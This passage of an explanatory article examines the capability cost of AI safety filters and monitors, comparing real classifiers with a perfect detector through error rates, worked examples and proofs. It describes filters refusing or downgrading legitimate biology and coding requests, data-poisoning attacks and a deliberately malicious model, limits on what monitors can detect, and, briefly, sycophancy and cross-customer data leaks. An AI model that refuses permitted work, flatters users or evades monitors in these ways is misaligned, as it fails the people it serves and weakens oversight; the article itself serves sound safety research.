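# The capability cost of AI safety filters, measured against a perfect detector

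## What safety filters discard, and what a perfect detector would keep

A safety filter is a rule or an automatic classifier that removes, blocks or reroutes items it flags as harmful. Developers filter the text that a model learns from, the contributions that outsiders make to a shared system, and the questions and answers that pass through a finished product. All of these filters make mistakes. They catch honest contributions, ordinary biology papers and students' questions about viruses along with poisoned data and requests for help with weapons, so the system learns less or does less. Researchers call this loss a safety tax.

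Part of the loss comes from detection mistakes, and better detection could recover some of it. Another part comes from the rule itself, since a rule against dangerous biology also forbids some biology that drug developers need. One way to separate the two is to ask how much would still be lost with a perfect detector, which would remove every forbidden item and nothing else.

### Where filters act

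Some AI systems include parts that their operators did not make. In *Among Us*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026) studied groups of language models that answer questions together. A router may pick one model for each question, the models may debate, or the operator may merge their parameters into a single model. Their basic group had five versions of a small open model, each fine-tuned (trained further) for a different domain. To these they added a sixth, engineered to give wrong, misleading or unsafe answers. One filter they tried was a separate supervisor model that scores each member's first answers and disables the lowest scorers. Because the supervisor judges only those answers, a harmless model that answers poorly looks much like the harmful one.

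Most of what a language model knows comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text from a large corpus. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) started from about 410 million web documents and removed those with biology that might be relevant to weapons. The first filter removed the 8.42% of pretraining documents that contained two or more terms from a list of 6,178 technical terms. The list includes "filoviruses", the family to which Ebola belongs, but also "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine". In a gentler variant, used only for the last stretch of training, a small classifier rescored the documents that the list had caught and kept nearly half of them.

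Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use on June 9, 2026, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Smaller AI systems, called classifiers, check what users ask and what the model answers. When the biology classifier is triggered, the user instead gets an answer from Opus 5, a model that is weaker at biology. Anthropic calls this a fallback. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company wrote that it had intentionally launched with "almost all biology queries blocked," knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users.

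A filter's effects are harder to reverse when it is applied before training. Anthropic rewrote and retrained its biology classifier over several weeks without rebuilding Fable 5. When a pretraining filter discards a document, the model is trained without it, and adding it later requires more training.

### Two errors and a threshold

A filter removes or keeps each item, and the rule behind it defines which items are forbidden and which are allowed. The filter makes an error when its decision disagrees with the rule. A false positive is an allowed item that the filter removes, and a false negative, or missed item, is a forbidden item that it keeps. A true positive is a forbidden item that the filter removes, and a true negative is an allowed item that it keeps.

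A filter's recall is the share of forbidden items that it removes, and its precision is the share of removed items that were actually forbidden. On the harder of two test sets, the term list of O'Brien and colleagues had a recall of 98.21% and a precision of 44.02%. That test set held roughly 10,800 documents on the target topic and 19,500 others, so the list made about 10,600 correct removals, 200 misses and 13,500 false positives. It removed more than two-thirds of the off-topic documents. About half of the false positives come from how the team built the test, which included some 6,600 off-topic web pages that the list had already flagged. The rest were mostly scientific papers and rewritten versions of them. The researchers openly preferred to remove too much in order to miss little.

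Precision also depends on something outside the filter, the base rate, which is the share of forbidden items among everything that arrives. Write *b* for the base rate, *r* for recall and *f* for the share of allowed items that the filter wrongly removes. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{rb}{rb + f(1-b)}$$

Suppose a monitor catches 95% of forbidden requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If one request in ten is forbidden, a million requests yield 95,000 true positives and 9,000 false positives, so precision is about 91%. If one in a thousand is forbidden, the same monitor yields 950 true positives and 9,990 false positives, and precision falls below 9%. A precision figure from a laboratory test, where a third or half of the items may be forbidden, is therefore a poor guide to precision in a product whose users are nearly all honest.

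Most classifiers produce a score, and the developer picks a threshold above which items are discarded. O'Brien and colleagues set theirs at 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1 and discarded a document if any passage in it scored higher. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) chose 0.939 in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, an Anthropic study of text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Different classifiers spread their scores differently, so the teams' strictness can be compared only by the resulting errors, not by the thresholds.

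The scores of forbidden and allowed items overlap, so moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. A virology lecture and a passage on making a virus more transmissible share much of their vocabulary, and some lectures will score higher than some dangerous passages. If the developer lowers the threshold, the filter removes more forbidden items and more allowed ones, so misses fall and false positives rise. Raising the threshold does the reverse. To reduce both errors at once, the developer needs a better classifier or more information about each item.

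Whether a filter should err toward catching too much or too little depends on how harmful each error is. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that even a poor classifier can filter pretraining data effectively, given enough training compute, if the developer lowers the threshold and accepts the loss of precision. Anthropic reasoned similarly about Fable 5. Because misuse in biology could be catastrophic, it set the boundary well within the range of harmless requests and called the harmless requests this catches a safety margin. Anthropic's *redeploying fable 5* describes a similar effect outside biology, where a new classifier flags benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

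### The oracle and the perfect detector

Work on data poisoning, in which an attacker slips false examples into a model's training data, offers a clear precedent for measuring a filter against a perfect one that cannot be built. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) treats poisoning as a game that starts with *n* clean examples. The attacker, who knows the clean data and the defence, adds poisoned examples equal in number to a fraction ε of *n*. The defender removes whatever looks like an outlier and trains on the rest. The aim was to find the worst that any attacker could do.

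Steinhardt and colleagues analysed "oracle" defenders, which have access to the true distribution behind the clean data. For a task with two classes, such as telling a handwritten 1 from a 7, the oracle has the true centre of each class and discards any example too far from its own centre. A real defender has to estimate the centres from data the attacker has already tampered with, so the attacker can shift the estimates. The oracle still provides a useful bound because, as the paper puts it, "if even an oracle can be attacked, then we should be worried." In their experiments, the oracle defence withstood attacks on image datasets but not on a set of film reviews.

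This oracle falls short of a perfect detector because it knows where honest data tend to lie but not which examples the attacker added. It therefore removes honest examples far from the centre and keeps poisoned ones close to it. The paper mentions cut-offs that remove 30% of the data. Its bound treats the defender as if it had kept all the clean examples, which is a fair approximation only if the filter is not too aggressive. That simplification is sensible for studying what attackers can achieve, but it leaves out what honest contributors lose.

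A perfect detector would classify every item correctly. In the poisoning game, it would delete all the attacker's examples and keep all the clean ones, including the unusual ones. Nobody can build one for a live system, but an experimenter who planted the poison can get the same result by training without it. The benign-only group in Yang and colleagues' study is an example. A developer looking at real traffic doesn't know the true status of each item, and so can only estimate how far the filter falls short of a perfect detector.

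### What "perfect" refers to

In a shared system, whether an item counts as malicious depends on who contributed it. Yang and colleagues classed their models as benign or malicious by how they had made them, so a perfect detector removes every malicious model, however well it performs. This is a standard for sorting models, and a system can sometimes score higher by also dropping benign models that do not help. With one of their routers, a malicious model cut accuracy on school mathematics problems from 57.6% to 42.0%. A supervisor that disabled the lowest-scoring models raised accuracy to 60.7%, above that of the benign-only group, presumably because it also disabled benign models that were bad at mathematics.

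A detector can be perfect only relative to a set of labels, and for pretraining data those labels depend on a document's topic, not its author's motives. O'Brien and colleagues labelled as forbidden a collection that included the papers behind a public test of weapons-related biology, and labelled a collection of general biology papers as allowed. If a vaccine researcher's paper belongs to the forbidden collection, removing it is a true positive, however good the researcher's reasons for writing it. The line between the two collections is a matter of judgement. Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents, so they tested their classifiers on harmful and harmless texts that a language model had written for the purpose.

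The developer's policy is the standard for judging a monitor on a deployed model. Anthropic gives two examples of why that policy is hard to write. Makers of live vaccines must grow the pathogen they hope to prevent, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of work on toxic components of snake venom. Such work is dual-use, meaning it can serve beneficial or harmful ends, and the wording of a request may not show which. Anthropic's policy in August 2026 was to send dual-use requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model. A drug developer whose question falls under that policy loses the stronger model's help, but the monitor has made no error, because a perfect detector would also have sent the question to the weaker model.

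The number of false positives depends on what the filter is supposed to block. Anthropic describes many of the blocks at Fable 5's launch as false positives, although it had blocked nearly all biology on purpose. The launch classifier made few errors if it was supposed to block all biology, but a great many if it was supposed to block only harmful or dual-use content. The second standard is better because Anthropic never regarded questions about symptoms or lab results as dangerous. It blocked them because its classifier could not yet reliably separate them from harmful or dual-use questions, so these blocks count as losses from imperfect detection.

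### Where the word "tax" comes from

The word "tax" came from a broader debate about alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Wiktionary traces the phrase *alignment tax* to an August 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano meant what he would lose "if I insist on alignment." Yudkowsky's page *aligning adds time* had proposed that a careful project would need at least 50% longer than one that took every shortcut, or two years longer if that was less.

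*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) tested for an alignment tax by giving language models a 4,600-word prompt of exemplary conversations and checking whether they got worse at other work, such as writing code. Performance fell in small models but hardly at all in large ones. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike later separated three kinds of tax: lost performance, the effort and expense of development, and delay before release. He counted refusals of legitimate requests as lost performance.

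"Safety tax" began as a synonym for "alignment tax". *Alignment Tax*, markovial's reference entry on the Alignment Forum, uses both names for the combination of developer time, extra computing and lost performance, and *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) still counts the difficulty of implementing a technique as part of the tax. Other papers use "safety tax" more narrowly. *Safety Tax* (2025) applies it to the reasoning ability that a model loses when developers train it to be safe, and *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) defines it as the model's reasoning score before that training minus its score afterward.

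For a filter, the term "tax" is also narrower in that it covers only the useful capability or service lost because of the filter, and excludes staff time, computing and delay. The filtering pipeline of O'Brien and colleagues added less than 1% to the computing needed for training. Leike would count that under development, but it is not part of the tax in this sense. The excluded items still matter, because a developer can sometimes avoid one kind of loss by accepting another. Anthropic wrote that waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months. It released the model with a crude one, so biology users lost some useful service instead.

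## How to calculate the tax and the part that can be recovered

To measure how much a filter reduces capability, an experimenter has to compare the filtered system to the same system without the filter and to the same system with perfect removal. If someone is attacking the system, a full measurement takes five runs.

| Run | Attack | Filter |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | None |
| Attacked | Present | None |
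| Defended | Present | The real filter |
| Perfect-removal | Present | Removes exactly the forbidden items |
| Filter-only | None | The real filter |

The model, the test questions and the amount of training are the same in every run. The difference in score between the clean and attacked runs is the damage the attack does when nothing stops it. The filter-only run shows how much the filter lowers the score when nobody is attacking and every removal is a false positive. The defended run can't isolate this effect, because its score reflects both the honest contributions the filter removed and the malicious ones it let in.

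Yang and colleagues had four of the five runs. The missing run, which their main results don't include, is one where a supervisor watches over a group without a malicious member. They added a malicious model to five benign ones, so perfect removal restores the original group, and the benign-only run serves as both the clean run and the perfect-removal run. If they had replaced a benign model instead, perfect removal would have left four models. No detector could have restored the fifth, so that loss would be due to the attack, not to the rule or the filter.

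Testing a filter for pretraining data, or a monitor on a finished product, usually takes only three runs: one with no filter, one with the real filter and one with perfect removal. Papers about dangerous viruses don't make a model worse at virology, and a request for help with a weapon doesn't make the model's next answer worse. The harm from this material falls on other people, so the experimenter has to count it separately.

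### Four parts of the loss

Write $V$ for the useful capability or service that a system delivers, with a subscript for the filter in place. $V_{\text{none}}$ is the system with no filter and no attack. The total loss then splits into four parts:

$$\text{total loss} = \underbrace{(V_{\text{none}} - V_{\text{perfect}})}_{\text{rule cost}} + \underbrace{(V_{\text{perfect}} - V_{\text{best}})}_{\text{information cost}} + \underbrace{(V_{\text{best}} - V_{\text{real}})}_{\text{detector cost}} + \underbrace{K}_{\text{running cost}}$$

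The rule cost is the part of the tax that would remain even with a perfect detector, such as the help a drug developer loses under a ban on dual-use questions.

$V_{\text{best}}$ belongs to the best attainable detector, which makes the fewest errors possible with only the information that the real filter receives. Suppose a pharmacologist and a poisoner type exactly the same question about a toxin. A filter that receives only the question must treat them alike, so even the best one makes errors on such questions. The next section covers proofs that some of these errors are unavoidable. The resulting loss is the information cost, which shrinks only if the filter receives more information, such as who is asking.

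The detector cost is the part of the lost capability that a better detector could recover using the same information. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026 while still barring dual-use work. This change mostly reduced the detector cost and left the rule cost in place.

Running a classifier takes computing power and adds delay. Neither is part of the tax in the narrow sense, but both belong in the total because a developer may be able to reduce mistakes by using a larger, slower classifier. Sometimes a smaller classifier is more accurate. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, two small purpose-built models with a combined 122 million parameters recognised medical text better than a general-purpose model with 395 million.

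Nobody can run the best attainable detector, so an experiment can measure only the sum of the information cost and the detector cost, $V_{\text{perfect}} - V_{\text{real}}$. If engineers build a better detector from the same information, the detector cost was at least as large as the improvement. A proof can set a lower bound on the information cost. The part of the sum that remains after subtracting both lower bounds could belong to either cost.

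All of these quantities need the same stated limit on missed harm, since a filter that removes nothing has no tax. If the limit is 50 missed items per million, for example, the best attainable detector is the one that loses the least useful service while staying within it. Without a limit, a pretraining filter that misses some forbidden papers can beat the perfect detector on useful capability, because the model learns some legitimate biology from those papers. *Shaping capabilities* handles this by trying many thresholds and comparing filters that make a model perform equally badly on medicine, the forbidden subject in its experiments.

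### The share of the gap recovered

When an attack lowers useful performance, a defence can be summarised by how far it closes the gap between no defence and perfect removal:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{V_{\text{defended}} - V_{\text{attacked}}}{V_{\text{perfect}} - V_{\text{attacked}}}$$

A share of 0 means the filter achieved nothing, and a share of 1 means it did as well as a perfect detector.

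Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) used the same arithmetic in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* to study whether people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They had a small model stand in for the people, and trained one copy of a large model on its error-prone labels. They trained a second copy on correct labels to serve as a ceiling. Their "performance gap recovered" is the first copy's lead over the small model divided by the ceiling's lead over the small model. It was typically about half when a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on language tasks. A score of 1 means much the same for a filter, but a score of 0 means that the system is as badly off as it would be with no defence, whereas in their study it means that the large model only matches its supervisor.

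The ratio is easy to misread. The table below calculates it for some of Yang and colleagues' router results. Scores are percentages, and the last two columns summarise the same defence in two ways. A reward model is one trained to score answers.

| Test and defence | Clean | Attacked | Defended | Baseline retained | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declining improper requests, reward-model supervisor | 56.8 | 36.8 | 54.1 | 95% | 0.87 |
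| School mathematics, language-model supervisor | 57.6 | 42.0 | 60.7 | 105% | 1.20 |
| Programming, random pick from the router's top two models | 89.3 | 83.6 | 72.1 | 81% | −2.02 |
| School mathematics with another router, reward-model supervisor | 73.8 | 72.8 | 69.2 | 94% | −3.60 |
| Following instructions, language-model supervisor | 17.6 | 17.6 | 20.4 | 116% | undefined |

Yang and colleagues report the percentage of the baseline score retained and call it a recovery rate. On the test of declining improper requests, this rate is 95%, but the group already retained 65% with no defence. The random-pick defence raised the score on that test from 36.8% to 42.9%, which is 76% of the baseline but recovers only about 30% of the loss caused by the attack.

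Values below 0 or above 1 can be genuine. The share of 1.20 reflects the supervised group's lead over the benign-only group. The −2.02 for programming means the defence lowered accuracy by more than the attack had, presumably because a random pick often sends programming questions to the router's second choice.

The −3.60 makes a small drop look large. The attack lowered the score by only one percentage point in that setting, so the formula divides by 0.01, and a further drop of 3.6 points becomes a share of −3.60. The language-model supervisor scored 74.4% in the same setting, for a share of 1.60. In the last row of the table, the attack did no damage, so the share is undefined. EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the work of Burns and colleagues with open models, had the same problem. It left out four of 25 datasets because every model scored above 0.999 on them, and one of its graphs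 cuts off some extremely low ratios.

The share recovered also makes a defence look better when the attack is stronger. The supervisor that recovered 87% of the gap faced an attack that lowered performance by 20 points, and it fell 2.7 points short of perfect removal. If the attack had lowered performance by only 5 points, the same shortfall would have meant a share of 46%.

A careful report therefore gives the gap in points beside the share, and omits the share when the gap is within the test's noise. It can also add up the gains and the gaps across tests before dividing. For the reward-model supervisor and the attack in the first row of the table, pooling five tests this way gives a share of 81%, compared with 97% of baseline retained.

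For a monitor on a product, the unfiltered system is already the most useful one, so the formula needs a starting point other than the attacked run, such as the old filter. The share is then the improvement from the old filter to the new one, divided by the improvement from the old filter to a perfect detector.

### A million requests

Suppose a product receives a million requests, of which 0.1%, or 1,000, are harmful. Its monitor has a recall of 95%, so it catches 950 harmful requests and misses 50. It also wrongly flags 0.5% of the 999,000 harmless requests, which produces 4,995 false positives. Only 950 of its 5,945 flags are correct, a precision of 16%. A critic could accurately report that 84% of the blocked requests were harmless, even though 99.5% of harmless requests went through.

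If the product refuses every flagged request, honest users lose 4,995 answers, or 0.5% of their service. The rule in this example forbids only harmful requests, so the rule cost is zero and detection mistakes cause the whole loss. Suppose the best possible detector reading the same text would still wrongly flag 2,000 requests while missing no more than 50 harmful ones. The information cost is then 2,000 answers, and the detector cost is the remaining 2,995. The running cost affects every user, including those the monitor never flags. If each check takes a tenth of a second, a million requests add up to about 28 hours of waiting.

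If flagged requests instead go to a weaker model whose answers are worth 80% as much, each false positive loses a fifth of an answer's value. The total loss falls from 4,995 answers to the equivalent of 999, or 0.1% of honest service. A developer that still refused flagged requests would have to eliminate four-fifths of the false positives to reduce the loss as much.

Whether 80% is realistic depends on the type of task. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives scores for the September successor to Fable 5 with and without credit for tasks on which a fallback model helped. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of tasks done by typing commands into a computer, the scores imply that 16 of the 23 tasks with fallback help succeeded (70%), compared with 211 of the other 244 (86%), a ratio of about 0.8. On SRE Bench, another test, 32 of the 195 tasks with fallback help succeeded (16%), compared with 28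 of the other 67 (42%), a ratio of about 0.4. These ratios are rough, since the flagged tasks may have been harder than the others.

A fallback also answers the 950 harmful requests that the monitor caught. If the weaker model gives their senders just 5% of the help they wanted, it does as much harm as 47.5 missed requests, which nearly doubles the harm from the 50 that got past the monitor. *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, by the technology blogger paddo (2026), reports that every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests of Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback model. A fair comparison between refusal and fallback has to count this harm against the same limit.

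### Choosing a unit

Accuracy points are the simplest unit for measuring the tax, and they work best when the same model takes the same test with and without the filter. Fable 5.1 and Anthropic's restricted model Mythos 5.1 have the same weights, so the difference between their scores comes from the safeguards. That difference was 5.1 points on Terminal-Bench. According to paddo, the tasks involved no cybersecurity, which would mean the loss came from false positives. But a one-point drop doesn't necessarily represent the same loss of capability on every test, and a test whose questions nearly every model gets right may show no loss at all.

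For pretraining filters, researchers can convert prediction loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, into equivalent training compute. They train unfiltered models of several sizes and plot each one's loss against the compute used to train it. On logarithmic axes the points lie close to a line, roughly $\text{loss} = aC^{-b}$, where $C$ is compute. If a filtered model trained with compute $C$ predicts allowed text only as well as an unfiltered one trained with a smaller amount $C'$, the tax is $1 - C'/C$. With $b = 0.05$, a loss only 1% higher is equivalent to training with 18% less compute. The tax is therefore little guide to whether users would notice the difference. *Shaping capabilities* uses this conversion mainly on the forbidden subject, where a large slowdown is the aim, and also tests its models on exam questions and free-form answers.

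Companies that run a product tend to count sessions rather than requests. Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester, recorded fallbacks in about 8% of the tasks in its index, mostly on science questions. The two figures are compatible because science questions make up a smaller share of ordinary use than of the index. If a monitor wrongly flags a fraction $f$ of requests independently of one another, the chance that it interrupts an honest session of $n$ requests is $1-(1-f)^n$. At the example's 0.5% rate, a session of 20 requests has a 9.5% chance of at least one false alarm. Real flags cluster by topic, so the chance would be lower for most people and much higher for a few.

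The amount of work lost to an interruption also varies, and one false positive partway through a task can waste the whole task. LatchBio, which makes software for biologists, found that on most of its benchmarks the majority of Fable 5.1's refusals came after the model had begun its analysis. In the median of these cases, the model had already run four commands.

The unit closest to what users care about weights each honest task by its value:

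$$\text{tax} = \frac{\sum_i v_i\,\ell_i}{\sum_i v_i}$$

Here $v_i$ is the value of task $i$ without the filter and $\ell_i$ is the fraction lost, which is 1 for a refusal and 0.2 for the fallback in the example. Developers don't observe $v_i$. They can use the price paid or the working time saved instead, but a student's question about a virus may be worth more than its price.

An average can hide a concentrated loss, whatever the unit. When Vals AI counted tasks with fallback help as failures, its overall index for Fable 5.1 fell only from 67.87% to 66.85%, but SRE Bench fell from 22.90% to 10.69%. In the million-request example, suppose that biologists send 10,000 of the requests and receive 4,000 of the false positives. They would lose service on 40% of their requests, and everyone else would lose it on about 0.1%.

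A developer could break down false positives by profession or subject with a method Pinterest uses to estimate the share of views that go to forbidden content. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam et al., 2026) describes the method. Each day, the Pinterest team draws one random sample in which riskier and more widely viewed items are more likely to be selected, then reweights the results to correct for this. The team also stores how each item's views divide among countries and parts of the site, so it can calculate a separate rate for any of them.

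### When the labels are wrong

All these calculations assume we know which items are truly forbidden. On real traffic, the labels usually come from human reviewers or a language model acting as judge, and both make mistakes.

When harmful requests are rare, even a very good judge miscounts them. If 0.1% of requests are harmful and the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of the requests it flags are harmless, as Dobi and colleagues point out. If such a judge has a recall of 90% and labels all one million requests, it flags 900 of the 1,000 harmful ones and 999 harmless ones, which gives nearly twice the true rate.

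A standard correction uses the judge's own error rates. If $p$ is the rate it reports, $r$ its recall and $f$ its false positive rate, the estimated true rate is

$$\theta = \frac{p - f}{r - f}$$

With $p = 0.1899\%$, $r = 90\%$ and $f = 0.1\%$, this gives the correct 0.1%. But if the developer mistakenly uses $f = 0.15\%$, the result drops to 0.044%, less than half the true value. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) therefore pairs the correction with a confidence interval and estimates the judge's error rates from examples with known labels.

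The denominator $r - f$ measures the judge's quality. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. When it is small, the correction magnifies every error. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found that comparisons between models are especially fragile. On a set of biology questions, one judge's $r - f$ was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. Applying a single correction to both models produced a confident finding that the better model was worse. The same could happen when comparing a filtered model with an unfiltered one, because filtering may change the style of the answers as well as their quality. Testing the judge separately on each model's answers guards against this.

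The judge and the filter may also make the same mistakes. A judge that reviews flagged requests sees mostly borderline cases, and it may react to the same alarming words that triggered the filter. Suppose the judge in the example upholds a fifth of the 4,995 false positives and gets everything else right. The developer would count 3,996 false positives and believe the monitor's precision was 33%, twice its true value. If the developer later checked the filter against a more careful standard, the tax could appear to rise even though the product hadn't changed.

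Pretraining filters have a related problem, because their developers often train and test them on machine-generated labels. The best token classifier in *Shaping capabilities* disagreed with its reference labels 11% of the time, but the labels were noisy, so the classifier may have been correct in some of those cases. The labels also mark text about medicine, while an ideal filter would remove the text that makes a model more capable at medicine, so even a classifier that matched every label could fall short of the ideal.

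Missed harm is the hardest quantity to check. In the example, 50 harmful requests are among the roughly 994,000 that the monitor let through. A judge with a 0.1% false positive rate that found 45 of them would also raise about 994 false alarms. A less sensitive judge might find none, but that wouldn't show that there were none. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions, examined a judge that caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect. It concluded that without independent human labels, a reported rate of zero puts no limit on the true rate. A developer can instead plant harmful requests in test traffic and count how many get through, though the result holds only for real attacks that resemble the planted ones.

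## Proofs about telling harmful text from harmless text

Some harmful text looks exactly like harmless text, so no filter that sees only the text can separate the two. A short statistical argument gives the smallest number of errors that any such filter can make, whether it is a list of words or a very large language model.

### The overlap between harmless and harmful text

Suppose that harmless items follow a probability distribution $P$ and harmful items follow $Q$, so that $P(x)$ is the share of harmless items that consist of exactly the text $x$, and $Q(x)$ is the share of harmful items that do. The total variation distance, $\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$, is the largest difference, over all sets of texts, between the share of harmful items in the set and the share of harmless items in it. If some set contains 95% of the harmful items and 5% of the harmless ones, the distance is at least 0.9. The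 distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when no text occurs among both harmful and harmless items.

Write $f$ for a filter's false positive rate and $m$ for its miss rate, the share of harmful items that it lets through. The basic limit is

$$f + m \;\ge\; 1 - \mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$$

To see why, let $B$ be the set of texts that the filter flags. Then $f = P(B)$ and $m = 1 - Q(B)$, so $f + m = 1 - [Q(B) - P(B)]$. By definition, $Q(B) - P(B)$ cannot exceed the total variation distance.

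The filter with the lowest sum of false positive rate and miss rate can be found by considering each text separately. Flagging $x$ adds $P(x)$ to the false positive rate, and passing it adds $Q(x)$ to the miss rate, so the filter should flag $x$ whenever $Q(x)$ is larger, that is, whenever the likelihood ratio $Q(x)/P(x)$ is above 1. Each text then contributes the smaller of its two probabilities, and these contributions add up to $1 - \mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$. Kandasamy, Jia and Yang (2024) prove in their lecture notes *Le Cam's Method* that no other test has a lower sum. Mandap, Hipolito and colleagues (2026) show in *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* that filters do no better by deciding partly at random.

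If the distance is 0.9 and the developer limits misses to 5% of harmful items, the filter will wrongly flag at least 5% of harmless ones. With 999,000 harmless requests, at least 49,950 would go unanswered. The monitor in the earlier million-request example missed 5% of harmful requests and wrongly flagged only 0.5% of harmless ones, which requires a distance of at least 0.945.

The limit applies to the sum of the two rates, and it can greatly overstate how well a filter can do when one of them must be very low. Suppose a filter scores each item, and the scores of harmless and harmful items follow two bell curves of equal width whose distance is 0.9.

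| Misses allowed | False positive rate required by the limit | Lowest rate attainable with the bell curves |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 1% | 9% | 17% |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 42% |

The same happens when false positives have to be rare. *Closed-Form Noise Calibration Against Membership Inference for Random-Allocation DP-SGD* (2026) examines tests for whether a model was trained on a particular record. At a distance of 0.1 and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the basic limit would let a test catch 10.1% of cases, but the best possible test caught about 0.2%. Developers who fear a catastrophe want very few misses, so their information cost may be well above the minimum implied by the basic limit.

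### When honest and malicious users ask the same question

For *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) wrote 115 sets of prompts, each built around one task. Each set has a version with a clearly honest purpose, a version with a clearly malicious purpose, and a dual-use version that leaves the purpose open.

When honest and malicious users type the same dual-use prompt, the total variation distance between their text distributions is 0, so the false positive rate and miss rate of any filter that reads only the prompt must add up to at least 1. Such a filter can hold misses to 5% by blocking the prompt at random 95% of the time, but it then also blocks 95% of honest users.

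The effect on a whole product depends on how common such questions are. Suppose one dual-use question makes up 2% of the 999,000 harmless requests and 10% of the 1,000 harmful ones, and the filter can sort everything else perfectly. The question then comes from 19,980 honest users and 100 malicious ones. To miss no more than 50 harmful requests, the filter has to block the question half the time, which denies an answer to 9,990 honest users. This loss is all information cost, though it would be rule cost if the rule forbade the question regardless of who asks it. The basic limit does not imply this loss, because the overall distance is 0.98 and a miss rate of 5% satisfies the limit with no false positives.

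Giving a filter more information about the user changes the two distributions it has to tell apart. Schnell (2026) makes this point in *Who Wrote This?* about detectors of AI-written essays, which have only the finished essay, while a teacher can question the student and choose each question based on the last answer. Extra information can never make the best possible detector worse, but it may not improve it. If malicious users claim to be vaccine researchers as convincingly as real ones do, asking about their work leaves the distance between the distributions at 0. An identity check helps only if it is harder for malicious users to pass. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) points out that the limit covers everything supplied to the monitor, including any reference records.

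The system can also reduce the harm of an error without telling users apart, by giving a partial answer. However, Uppaal and colleagues found that when models kept to the risky topic but left out practical detail, a language model acting as judge still rated many answers unsafe. It rated far fewer unsafe when the models turned the request into a safer task and helped with that.

Some honest users' requests resemble malicious ones far more than others' do. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026), a paper on AI-written coursework, considers a university that promises every student a false positive rate below 1%. If the distance between AI-written text and the most similar student's writing is 0.05, the detector can catch at most 6% of AI-written submissions. Likewise, if a virologist's ordinary questions resemble those of someone planning an attack, a developer that guaranteed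 each virologist a low false positive rate would miss many of the attacker's questions, even if most of its users never ask anything similar.

### What errors cost over a whole conversation

A theorem in *Reflections and Fragments* (La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) connects the two kinds of error to their consequences. Before each answer, a monitor reads the conversation so far and labels it safe or risky. The system answers if the label is safe and otherwise refuses. The theorem compares this monitor with an exact monitor, which never mislabels a conversation. The correct label is risky if answering now could lead to harm even when the system refuses every later request.

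Let $\delta_{\text{FN}}$ be the highest probability, over all conversations that are unsafe to answer, that the monitor labels one safe. Let $\delta_{\text{FP}}$ be the highest probability, over all points where an honest user needs an answer, that it labels the conversation risky. For a conversation of $N$ turns,

$$\Pr(\text{harm}) \le N\,\delta_{\text{FN}}, \qquad \text{helpfulness} \ge (1-\delta_{\text{FP}}) \times \text{helpfulness with the exact monitor}$$

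With 20 turns, a miss rate of 0.1% and a false positive rate of 5%, the chance of harm is at most 2%, and honest users keep at least 95% of the help that the exact monitor would allow. A longer conversation weakens only the safety bound, because an attacker needs just one miss and gets another chance at every turn. At 1,000 turns, the same miss rate puts the upper bound on the chance of harm at 100%, so it no longer guarantees any safety.

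The safety bound assumes that a system that refuses every request causes no harm, and that any randomness in the monitor is fresh at each turn. The helpfulness bound needs more:

- An exact monitor exists, and it is always safe to answer when an honest user needs an answer.
- The honest user's prompts are fixed in advance, so they don't depend on earlier answers.
- Total helpfulness is the sum of the helpfulness of each turn, and a refusal contributes nothing.
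- When the monitor allows an answer, the system gives the most helpful one.

The first of these assumptions rules out dual-use questions that honest and malicious users word identically. Answering such a question is unsafe even when an honest user needs the answer, because the same conversation could have come from an attacker. The theorem therefore bounds the detector cost in cases where the rule cost and the information cost are both zero. The assumptions about separate turns are also optimistic for long tasks, in which one refusal can spoil earlier work.

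Developers can't put error rates from an ordinary test directly into the theorem, because both of its rates are worst cases over conversations and a test usually reports an average. If a monitor always blocks one particular harmless question, $\delta_{\text{FP}}$ is 1 and the helpfulness guarantee falls to zero, even if nobody asks that question.

### Harm that shows only in a second run

Suppose a company serves many customers with one AI system, and a customer asks which delivery address is on file. If the system replies with another customer's address, it has leaked data, but the reply may look just like a correct one. The difference appears only if someone changes the other customer's data and runs the request again, because a leaking system's reply can then change.

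*The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) studied properties of this kind, which concern a pair of runs. Another such property is sycophancy, in which a model's verdict follows the user's stated opinion. A single reply that agrees with the user could have come from an honest model or a sycophantic one.

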